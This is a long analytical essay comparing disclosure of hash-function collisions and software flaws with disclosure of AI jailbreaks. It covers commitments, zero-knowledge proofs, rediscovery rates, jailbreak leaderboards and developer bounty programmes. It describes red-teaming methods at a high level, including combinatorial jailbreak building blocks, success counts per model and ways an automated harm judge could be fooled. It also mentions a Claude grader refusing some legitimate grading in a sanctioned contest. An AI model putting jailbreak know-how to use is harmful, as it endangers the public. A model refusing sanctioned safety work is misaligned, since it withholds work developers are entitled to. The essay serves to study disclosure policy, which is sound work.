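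A few days later, when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. This does not contradict Davies, who had claimed only progress towards one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies also expects a universal jailbreak to work consistently and to carry a user through a process that needs many exchanges with the model, so an attack that only sometimes manages several steps does not qualify.

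Anthropic also said that it had not received even a narrow jailbreak of concern that "led to a harmful result", and that the jailbreaks it had seen produced either benign answers or minor findings that gave no help beyond what other models offer. This is harder to reconcile with the institute's description of its responses as malicious. Both could be right if the requests were malicious but the answers were no better than a weaker model's, or if the institute had not yet passed on its results. The public statements don't contain enough detail to tell which explanation is correct.

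Testers can also measure a jailbreak by the work it took, which is the closest anyone has come to a figure like 2^47 for these attacks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Effort is a much looser measure than calls to a compression function, because it depends on who does the work and what they already know. But testers can use it to show the public that a safeguard has become stronger without revealing how to defeat it.

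Reproducing findings can work well for ordinary software flaws, but it is slow. Anthropic has been using its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and pays six outside security firms to reproduce the findings before anyone reports them to the software's maintainers. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. But the models had produced 37,966 candidates, so the firms had reviewed only about one in six. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the process. Reviewing jailbreaks would probably be slower still, because a crashing program is easier to recognise than a dangerous answer.

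### Sealing a report with a hash

The finder of a flaw can also use a hash function to keep the method secret and prove later that the report describing it hasn't changed. The finder writes a full report, computes its hash and publishes only the hash, which cryptographers call a commitment. When the finder releases the report, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. If the report is short or predictable, an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matches, so a careful finder adds a long random string to the text before hashing it.

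The hash function has to be collision resistant. With MD5, a dishonest finder could use a chosen-prefix collision to prepare two different reports with the same hash, then release whichever suited them. Anthropic uses a newer function, SHA-3-512, for a public ledger of the software flaws its models have found. The ledger had 7,349 entries at the start of November 2026. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the program's maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the flaw's status and severity, and reveals the program and the type of flaw when the agreed disclosure period ends.

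Anthropic has good reason to hold back the details. When it announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, it described only some that developers had already fixed. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629.

A matching hash shows that a text existed by the time the hash became public, but the text could be mistaken or invented. Anthropic says that the "date committed" in its ledger of commitments comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants independent evidence of the date must rely on a saved copy of the page. The ledger does guard against someone committing to many guesses and later revealing only the correct ones, because Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries on the list and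 marks them, so readers can count them.

A commitment to a jailbreak would reveal almost nothing except that the finder claims to have one. It would be useful in a dispute over who found the jailbreak first, or if a developer fixed a flaw and then denied having known of it. But it may become impossible to check whether the jailbreak worked, a problem that commitments to software flaws mostly avoid. Years later, people can usually still obtain the old version of an open-source program and try the attack on it. When a company changes or retires a model that runs only on its own servers, nobody outside the company can test the prompt against the version it was written for. The finder could open the sealed report and prove that the prompt existed in June, but could not prove that it worked then.

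### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, a tool from cryptography, comes much closer to what Xie and Feng achieved with their colliding pair. It convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. The security company Trail of Bits gives the example of someone proving that two private numbers add up to 5. The reader can confirm the sum but doesn't learn whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

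*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to software flaws, so that finders could press a software maker to act without exposing its users. The system turns a program into a form that lets a finder prove that an input triggers a flaw while keeping the input secret. The paper demonstrates this on old versions of well-known programs, including one with Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked private data from servers.

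Google went further in March 2026 and used such a proof to announce a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. The attack would need a quantum computer much larger than any that existed. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a suitable machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or roughly a twentieth of the previous estimate. They withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations that the machine would carry out. Google urged other research teams to do the same in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

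The proof shows only that Google had a circuit of a stated size that correctly performs point addition, the step of the attack that takes the most computation, on most inputs. A public program tests the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts its operations. The program derives the inputs from the circuit, which prevents Google from choosing easy ones. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have practically no chance of passing every test. Google also published a hash of the circuit, which commits it to that circuit. But its widely reported estimate that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes also depends on assumptions about hardware that the proof does not cover.

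Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two features of their general approach, both of which they thought experts would expect. Craig Gidney, who had found the improved method, thought the announcement itself revealed more. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) wrote that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." The same objection applies to Xie and Feng's pair, and no such proof can avoid it, because a proof's purpose is to show that something is possible.

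The proof's more surprising failure was in the program that checked it. Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. The proof relied on mistakes in Google's code, rather than a quantum discovery, to understate the resources a circuit needed, and Google's unpatched checker accepted it. The forged proof claimed to use no Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. An expert would have found that number implausible, but the forger could have chosen a believable one.

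| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Support for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Trail of Bits | 1,164 | 0 | Forged proof, accepted before the repair |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | about 1.9 million | Published design |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | about 2.4 million | Published design |

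Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims survived. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave them much stronger support by presenting circuits of similar size that other researchers could examine. By September, entrants in an open challenge, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), had achieved lower figures than Google's. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than removing the need for it. It also credited Google with publishing its checking code, without which nobody could have found the mistakes.

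### What a zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak would need

To prove a jailbreak in this way, the finder would have to show that a secret prompt makes a particular model give a dangerous answer. The proof would have to cover all the model's calculations, which until recently took far too much computation to be practical. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, cited an estimate that a system called zkLLM would need 23 days of preparation and then 18 days to prove a text of 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, from a fairly small model.

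That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that the same system would need about 13 minutes of proving for 2,000 tokens, apparently because one proof can cover a whole text. *Sable*'s own method is 40 to 64 times faster for a model of a given size, though part of the gain comes from faster hardware. At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters would need less than a minute. *Sable*'s method does not yet hide any secrets, but a system called FlashProve does so at a similar speed, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant for commercial services that sell access to models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes only milliseconds but reveals some of the model's internal values.

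The amount of computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle. These systems let a company prove that it ran the model it promised while hiding the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A jailbreak finder wants to hide the prompt instead, but does not have the weights of a model like Fable 5, so only the developer could produce the proof. The finder would need help from the company whose product had failed. The proof would also have to cover the classifiers. If a model's weights are public, a finder could produce the proof alone. A company that wanted to settle disputes like the one with Pliny could more simply put a digital signature on every answer, together with the name of the model that wrote it.

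A signature still would not show whether the answer was dangerous. Google could write a program to test point addition because mathematics defines the right result exactly. For a jailbreak, the checking program would need an automatic test of harm, most likely another AI model acting as a judge. A finder could then search for a harmless answer that the judge wrongly rated as dangerous, much as Trail of Bits satisfied Google's checker without a better circuit. If the answer stayed secret, no expert could read it and catch the mistake.

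## How long a withheld method stays secret

Xie and Feng could prove that they had a collision without showing how they found it, but others could still find a method themselves. Withholding a method protects people only until that happens, and only if they or the developers they depend on use the time to fix or replace what is broken.

### A simple model of rediscovery

If other people find the method at a constant average rate of λ per month, the chance that it is still secret after t months is e^(-λt), and the average wait for rediscovery is 1/λ months. A method that has stayed secret for a year is then as likely to be found in the next month as it was in the first.

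Stevens answered Xie and Feng's challenge after 13 months. If that were the average wait, λ would be 1/13, and the probability that a method stays secret through a three-month embargo would be e^(-3/13), or about 79%. If the average wait were one month, the probability would be e^(-3), or about 5%. A fast repair can make up for a high λ. Even with an average wait of one month, a developer who fixes the flaw in three days has a 90% chance of finishing before anyone else finds it.

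The 13 months are a single observation, so they give only a very rough estimate of the average wait. Under this model, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about three and a half months to 43 years. The chance that a method stays secret through a three-month embargo could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

Stevens also knew that a single-block collision existed and could win $10,000 by finding another. An announcement or a prize can draw in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, which raises λ. If they triple the number of equally capable searchers, λ triples, and the 79% falls to 50%. The 13 months therefore don't measure how long the method would have stayed secret if Xie and Feng had kept the collision secret too.

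Withholding a method can stop offering protection even while the method stays secret, because someone may find another way to get the same result. Stevens found a different, slower method than Xie and Feng's that also produced single-block collisions, and this ended whatever protection their secrecy had offered against such collisions.

### The secret of 2004

An earlier method that Feng helped withhold stayed secret for less than seven months. In August 2004, he, Wang and their colleagues presented MD5 collisions without the algorithm that produced them, and outsiders immediately began analyzing the examples.

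On 16 August, *A collision in MD5'* (Rescorla, 2004) described an attempt to reproduce the result. Rescorla had to reverse the byte order and restore some missing zeros, and the hashes still did not match. Steve Burnett of Voltage Security then found that the group had started MD5 from the wrong initial values, so the messages collided in a slightly different function, which Rescorla called MD5'. Rescorla saw nothing special about the correct values and expected the attack to work on the real MD5 as well. The group soon confirmed this with two new collisions.

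Some people complained that the group's paper did not explain how to get a collision. *MD5 collisions?* rejects this complaint because the paper gave the differences between the colliding messages, and anyone who tried enough random pairs with those differences should eventually find a collision. The group's paper left out how they had arrived at the differences, but *MD5 collisions?* reports that its writer had understood the general technique by 18 August, with help from a colleague, Phil Hawkes.

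In March 2005 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima published a working method in *Finding MD5 Collisions*. Wang's group had needed about an hour on an IBM supercomputer to find the first block of a collision. Klima found it in two minutes on a notebook computer, and estimated that his method was 1,000 to 2,000 times faster for that block. For the second block, the group's method was 2 to 80 times faster than his. He estimated that his method was three to six times faster overall, and his first complete collision took eight hours on the notebook. From the uneven speeds, he inferred that the two methods probably differed for both blocks.

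Klima largely worked out his own method, which made the group's secret unnecessary. He had advantages that someone rediscovering a little-known flaw would lack, since the examples were public and much of his field was discussing them. The case suggests that a colliding pair and a few months can be enough for a capable outsider to find a method, but it is again only one case, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

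Even in a well-documented history, published answers like Klima's and Stevens's give only the latest date by which somebody else had a method. A silent attacker may have had one earlier. The makers of the Flame malware, who forged a Microsoft signature, appear to have had their own chosen-prefix collision method and had no reason to tell anyone. *Levchin prize for Marc Stevens' groundbreaking work on hash functions* (2020), from CWI, the research institute where Stevens works, lists his 2012 analysis of Flame among his achievements. He could do that analysis only because the malware had been discovered.

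Flame also shows that defenders may not use the time that secrecy gives them. In 2012, eight years after the first MD5 collisions and more than three years after the false certification authority, a forged signature based on MD5 could still pass as Microsoft's. If defenders leave a broken function in place that long, a few extra months of secrecy at the start make little difference.

### How often two people find the same flaw

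There are too few attacks on hash functions to estimate how often more than one person finds the same one, but there are many thousands of software flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) cites an early count by Andy Ozment, who found that Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

Herr and colleagues collected records of more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% of them had been reported by at least two parties. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The researchers had published higher figures for the two browsers a few months earlier. They then checked the records by hand and found that many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome had come from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

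These percentages can't be substituted directly for λ, because they don't cover a fixed period. The timing of the rediscoveries is more informative. In Chrome and Android, over 60% came within a month of the first report. If λ were constant and small enough that most flaws had only one finder, the rediscoveries would have been spread much more evenly over time.

A likely explanation is that some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half take an average of one month to be found again and half take an average of 13 months. After three months, 42% are still secret, and about 94% of those belong to the harder half. Of all the flaws still secret at that point, 75% will stay secret for another three months. The rate rises because the easy flaws have dropped out, not because the remaining ones have become harder to find. For a finder who does not know which kind of flaw they have, the risk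 is therefore highest in the first few weeks.

The rate of rediscovery can also jump. The Heartbleed flaw was in the encryption library OpenSSL for a little over two years before Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. That could be coincidence, but a new tool or new interest in a piece of software can also make an old flaw easy for several people to find at once.

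Studies of flaws deliberately kept secret give much lower rates. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) each year. At that rate, a three-month embargo would succeed more than 98% of the time. The research organisation RAND found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a zero-day's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to the security company Flashpoint.

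Part of the gap probably comes from selection. Bug trackers contain whatever people report, including flaws that many are looking for, whereas someone building a private stock has a reason to keep the flaws that rivals are unlikely to find. Neither kind of data includes everyone who finds a flaw. An attacker who finds one in Chrome does not file a duplicate report, and an honest researcher has no reason to report one that Google has already fixed. Herr and colleagues mention rare evidence from a private stock, a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Other people had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from that 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows what else it held.

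In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a set of Black Hat conference slides, RAND's Lillian Ablon gave two explanations for why software flaws stay secret for a long time and are rarely rediscovered. Flaws may be hard to find, in which case a secret is fairly safe. Or they may be so numerous that two people searching the same program rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one gives only modest protection because an attacker can use another. A low rediscovery rate fits both explanations, but the case for secrecy is very different under each, and the second matters a great deal for jailbreaks.

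### When the searcher is an AI model

Most of these figures come from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a lot of work. According to Lbath and colleagues, the usual 90-day embargo is based on the assumption that such discoveries are rare. In 2026 the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more became several times as frequent. If a new model can find a flaw that experts had missed for ten years, the fact that a flaw has gone unnoticed that long is poor evidence that it will stay secret for another three months.

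Researchers have started to measure whether one model can find flaws that another has found. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the files containing real flaws that AI systems had discovered, and counted a success only when a model identified the same flaw, not another of the same type. Across all runs, the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. With some added context, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Repeated scans helped, and dividing the same number of scans among several models helped more, because the models missed different flaws.

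*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) is a smaller test, with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Three other models each made three attempts at each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $61 in total, or $12 for each success, but it found only three of the six flaws. It might not have found the other three even with many more attempts.

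Both tests give mixed evidence about how long an embargo can last. A model that is given the right file skips much of the search, so rediscovery in the wild should be harder. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and a determined searcher can pay for far more than three attempts. As in the older data, some flaws are easy to find and others are hard. Someone who finds a flaw with a cheap scan should assume that others can too, while a flaw that only one expensive model has found may stay secret longer.

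So far there is little sign that attackers are getting ahead. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Patrick Garrity of the company VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for flaws in general. However, these numbers do not measure rediscovery during an embargo, because most people with a stolen or rediscovered flaw try not to be noticed, and an attack can begin after the flaw is public.

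### The maintainers' argument about embargoes

Open-source maintainers argued about this in April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates the handling of flaws for several large projects, began the discussion. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) worried that companies running AI services train on users' prompts and results, so that once one person has discussed a flaw with a model, the next person can find it more easily. Stanley was tempted to treat any flaw found with AI as trivial for others to discover and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Stanley also thought that maintainers should not use AI to write fixes for flaws that were still secret.

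Greg Dahlman replied that the training worry was probably misplaced. Embargoes on flaws reported to these lists last at most 14 days, and even 90 days is probably too short for a conversation to end up in a new model and become the main danger. He was more concerned about leaks from AI tools with careless security. He also thought the cost of discovery mattered, and distinguished a flaw found by running a small model on a desktop computer from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computation.

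Jacob Bachmeyer took the stronger view that any model will give a similar answer to another person who asks a similar question, and that maintainers should treat flaws found this way as already public. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, had found that Claude gave him at least some different results when he ran the same query again later. He was not sure whether this made things better or worse. The variation makes any one repeat less likely to expose the same flaw, but the results of many people running many scans would still overlap a lot, as *HoF-Bench* found.

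The most direct evidence comes from the maintainers who receive reports of security flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman saw duplicate reports arrive from different groups in the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws had been reported by more than one person.

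Bagnall's estimate of a third is well over twice the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found across their older records, but it is informal and covers one project over an unstated period. Someone signing as ROI AI wrote in the same thread that they had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and had heard of no duplicates. However, a maintainer who sees every report can more easily notice duplicates than someone who submits a dozen, especially if the project doesn't reply to each one.

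Even so, frequent rediscovery is not a conclusive argument against embargoes. Dahlman said that abandoning them would not produce fixes any faster and would interrupt maintainers with more emergencies. Bagnall added that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so it is now more important for everyone to install the fix at the same time, which takes some private coordination. Stanley, however, said that his projects' private process was "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports. Secrecy also hinders defenders by limiting how many people can help them.

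A short embargo with a quick fix fits most of this evidence better than a long embargo or none. If the average wait for a duplicate is a month, a flaw has about a 63% chance of staying secret for 14 days and about a 5% chance of staying secret for 90. But the shorter deadline is only better if maintainers can meet it, and the high volume of reports that makes rediscovery more likely also slows them down.

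### How many jailbreaks are waiting to be found

For jailbreaks, the best public evidence is in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), for which FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested leading models in June and July 2026. The paper estimates how common working prompts are, rather than how often two people discover the same one. That estimate is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep a prompt secret.

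The group collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The group drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. The group then tried all 1,500 on each model, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

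Testing every combination on every request was impractical, so Timm and colleagues used three rounds. A combination had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. They called it universal if it passed the last round in at least one area. This standard is weaker than requiring a combination to unblock every kind of harmful request, although some combinations worked in three or more areas.

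| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random | Chance that 30 random combinations all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 | probably above 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 | probably above 91% |

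The last column follows from the random results. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so a person who tried ten a month would most likely find a working one within three months, even without learning anything from the failures. An expert would hardly need to search, since 77% of the expert's combinations worked. This is Ablon's second possibility, where flaws are so numerous that keeping any one of them secret does almost nothing to protect the model.

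Secrecy is worth much more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the zero results don't rule out working combinations. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, or 300,000 out of 100 million, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The group also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which tend to do better against strong defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

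The counts for the two weaker models may well be too low. Software judged whether each answer was harmful, and compared with human verdicts on 600 examples, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. The judging did not cover whether the dangerous answers were correct. The dollar figures also assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

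FAR.AI practised partial disclosure itself, removing operational details from the public report. It gave the affected companies a full version before publication and offered that version to governments and established researchers on request. According to its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks could be found with about fifteen minutes of searching. Without the finished prompts, an attacker still has to spend time assembling them, but the published counts show which models to try. Naming those models also puts pressure on their developers to improve them, and every weakness the group found belongs to a class with a known defence.

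### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026, a month after the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak that worked on every model tested. Pliny withheld it for a "responsible disclosure period" and invited experts to get in touch. This resembled Xie and Feng's approach much more than the June screenshots did, although Pliny issued a private invitation instead of offering a public prize.

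Secrecy protected some models more than others. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model with safeguards as weak as Grok 4.5's had plenty of other jailbreaks to look for. Methods that also defeat the strongest safeguards are scarcer, so the case for withholding one is good for models with those safeguards. But the announcement also gave away the most about those models. Other jailbreakers learned from it that a single approach could beat all of the tested models, and the more they believed Pliny, the more reason they had to start looking for it.

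The invitation could instead improve safety if it brought in people able to repair the models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing on 3 August, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If a fix takes a few days, a method that others would find within a month is likely to stay secret long enough. If the developers don't receive the prompt during the disclosure period, they get only a general warning, and rival attackers get the same warning and the same amount of time.

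A finder who wants the flaw fixed while the method is still secret may get no help from the company. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, the developer of Grok, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and could not tell whether anyone was working on a fix.

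## Prizes and bounties: who pays, and for what result

Someone in Barton-Cooper's position, who has a working jailbreak and no reply from the developer, could follow Xie and Feng by keeping the method secret and offering a prize to anyone who finds another. Whether that would help depends on the terms of the offer. Contests to break something differ in who pays, what result wins, who judges the entries, who receives the winning method and what the winner may publish.

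Xie and Feng had already found an attack themselves when they offered their prize. They paid for a colliding pair different from their own and left the winner, Stevens, free to publish everything. AI developers pay for attacks on their own systems. They receive the method and usually restrict what the winner can say about it.

### Prizes for MD5 and SHA-1 collisions

The company CertainKey paid for the MD5 collisions of 2004 because it wanted to show that MD5 was insecure. It did not own MD5 and had no collision of its own. In March 2004 its founder, Jean-Luc Cooke, launched a project in which volunteers contributed computing time to a brute-force search for a collision, and the company offered C$10,000 for one. Wang's group, which found its collisions by analysis, announced them in August, and the volunteers stopped searching a week later.

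CertainKey awarded the money in February 2005. In a Slashdot notice, *CertainKey To Pay $10,000 For MD5 Collision*, jlcooke named Lai, Wang and Yu as the winners but not Feng, whom other accounts include. Klima did not publish his working method until the following month, so CertainKey paid for a result that anyone could check, without waiting to learn how to produce it. That suited a sponsor who wanted people to abandon MD5, but it would not suit one who wanted a jailbreak repaired, because the developer needs the method to repair it.

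The cryptography researcher Peter Todd removed the human judge. Todd (2013), in *REWARD offered for hash collisions for SHA1, SHA256, RIPEMD160 and others*, placed rewards at Bitcoin addresses controlled by short programs. Each program would release the money to anyone who supplied two different messages with the same hash, and other people could add to the fund. A sponsor therefore cannot refuse to pay, or argue that an entry is not new enough, as Xie and colleagues did about Stevens's entry.

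Todd also warned that the miners who process Bitcoin transactions could copy the two messages from a claim and take the reward themselves, because nothing in the claim tied the money to the person making it. The reward was also never likely to cover the cost of the work. *Sony finding SHA1 collisions?* (Todd, 2014) put the SHA-1 reward at 2.474 bitcoins, a tiny fraction of the $2.77 million that Todd had earlier cited as the estimated cost of an attack.

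On 23 February 2017 a team from CWI and Google, including Stevens, published the first collision for the full SHA-1 function and called it SHAttered. Google (2017) put the work at about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, or 2^63. According to Cryptonewz (2017), a Reddit user noticed the same day that somebody had claimed the Bitcoin reward. The claimant was apparently an outsider who had copied the team's result. Todd's program required only two colliding messages, which the team had just published. Each message could be no longer than 520 bytes, but a claimant could shorten the two files by removing the identical data after the collision. According to ERCIM News (2017), the team itself received a Pwnie Award from the security industry and a best-paper award at the CRYPTO conference.

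A prize for an output goes to whoever submits it first, even if someone else did the work. An entrant in a jailbreak contest, for example, could submit a prompt copied from social media. Xie and Feng prevented entrants from copying their colliding pair by asking for a different one, but somebody then had to decide what counted as different.

The SHAttered team published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash but withheld its code for 90 days. According to CWI's *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow*, the code would let anyone use the team's collision to make pairs of lookalike PDFs. Unlike Xie and Feng, the team announced when the secrecy would end. It also offered a free tool for detecting files made with a collision attack, and Google protected Gmail and Google Drive users automatically.

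The delay probably gave less protection than its length suggests. The published files already contained the result of the enormous computation, which the withheld program reused, so a programmer who understood the PDF format could try to write a similar program without repeating that work. Some people still thought the team was too open. In Dark Reading's *Google's SHA-1 Countdown Clock Could Undermine Enterprise Security*, a critic was alarmed that Google planned to publish code as well as a paper.

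### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks

Most of the jailbreak programmes that AI developers call bug bounties work like challenge prizes. The developer writes a set of dangerous questions and pays for a prompt that gets the model to answer all of them.

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened for applications in July 2025, offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt to get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in August and kept both sums, but required that the prompt not set off the company's moderation. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the ten questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize, though the company might still pay smaller sums for partial success. In July OpenAI (2026) made the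 programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Since 28 July only GPT-5.6 has been in scope, although OpenAI said it would tell participants of later changes.

Applicants to these programmes must give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic has a similar rule for its biological and chemical programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent.

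There are good reasons to keep a working prompt secret even after a developer fixes the weakness. The answers may help someone build a weapon, and the prompt may still work on another company's model. But that other company then needs to know about the weakness, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether these agreements allow a participant to warn it. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

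The agreements also limit what the public can learn from a prize. When OpenAI announced the $50,000 reward, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000, so outsiders cannot tell whether it raised the reward because nobody had succeeded or because somebody had.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for security vulnerabilities in its software to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, with bonuses making up the rest. The article does not mention jailbreaks, which OpenAI had already separated from security flaws. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems specific to AI, it excluded jailbreaks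 and directed people who look for them to its private campaigns.

Anthropic started paying for universal jailbreaks before OpenAI did. In summer 2024 it announced its *Model safety bug bounty*, which offered up to $15,000 for novel universal jailbreaks that defeated safeguards Anthropic had not yet deployed. It later reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and that none used a single jailbreak to get answers to all ten test questions.

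Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. The all-or-nothing rule also gives people less reason to report partial jailbreaks. Someone who gets nine answers has found a weakness the developer should know about, but cannot count on being paid for it.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced the next programme, which raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and again used classifiers that the company had not released. When it ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. The company also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. Anthropic can therefore learn a method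 from someone who did not discover it.

### Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic ran its most open contest from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions related to chemical weapons. The contest drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

Anthropic offered no prize money at first. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed them all in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000, and Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who entered as a team, won the $20,000. Anthropic judged one of the other two successful entries borderline universal and the other not universal, but it paid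 both entrants anyway, $25,000 in total. All the payments came to $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all the participants spent, though nearly all of them earned nothing.

By paying all four, Anthropic avoided the kind of argument that Xie and colleagues had with Stevens over what the prize was for. It could be generous because it wanted the methods, and a sponsor looking for weaknesses gains almost as much from a borderline entry as from a perfect one.

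Anthropic used Claude itself to judge the entries. The grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that regrading with an improved version would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. This low rate measures how often two automatic graders would disagree, not how often a chemist would have agreed with either.

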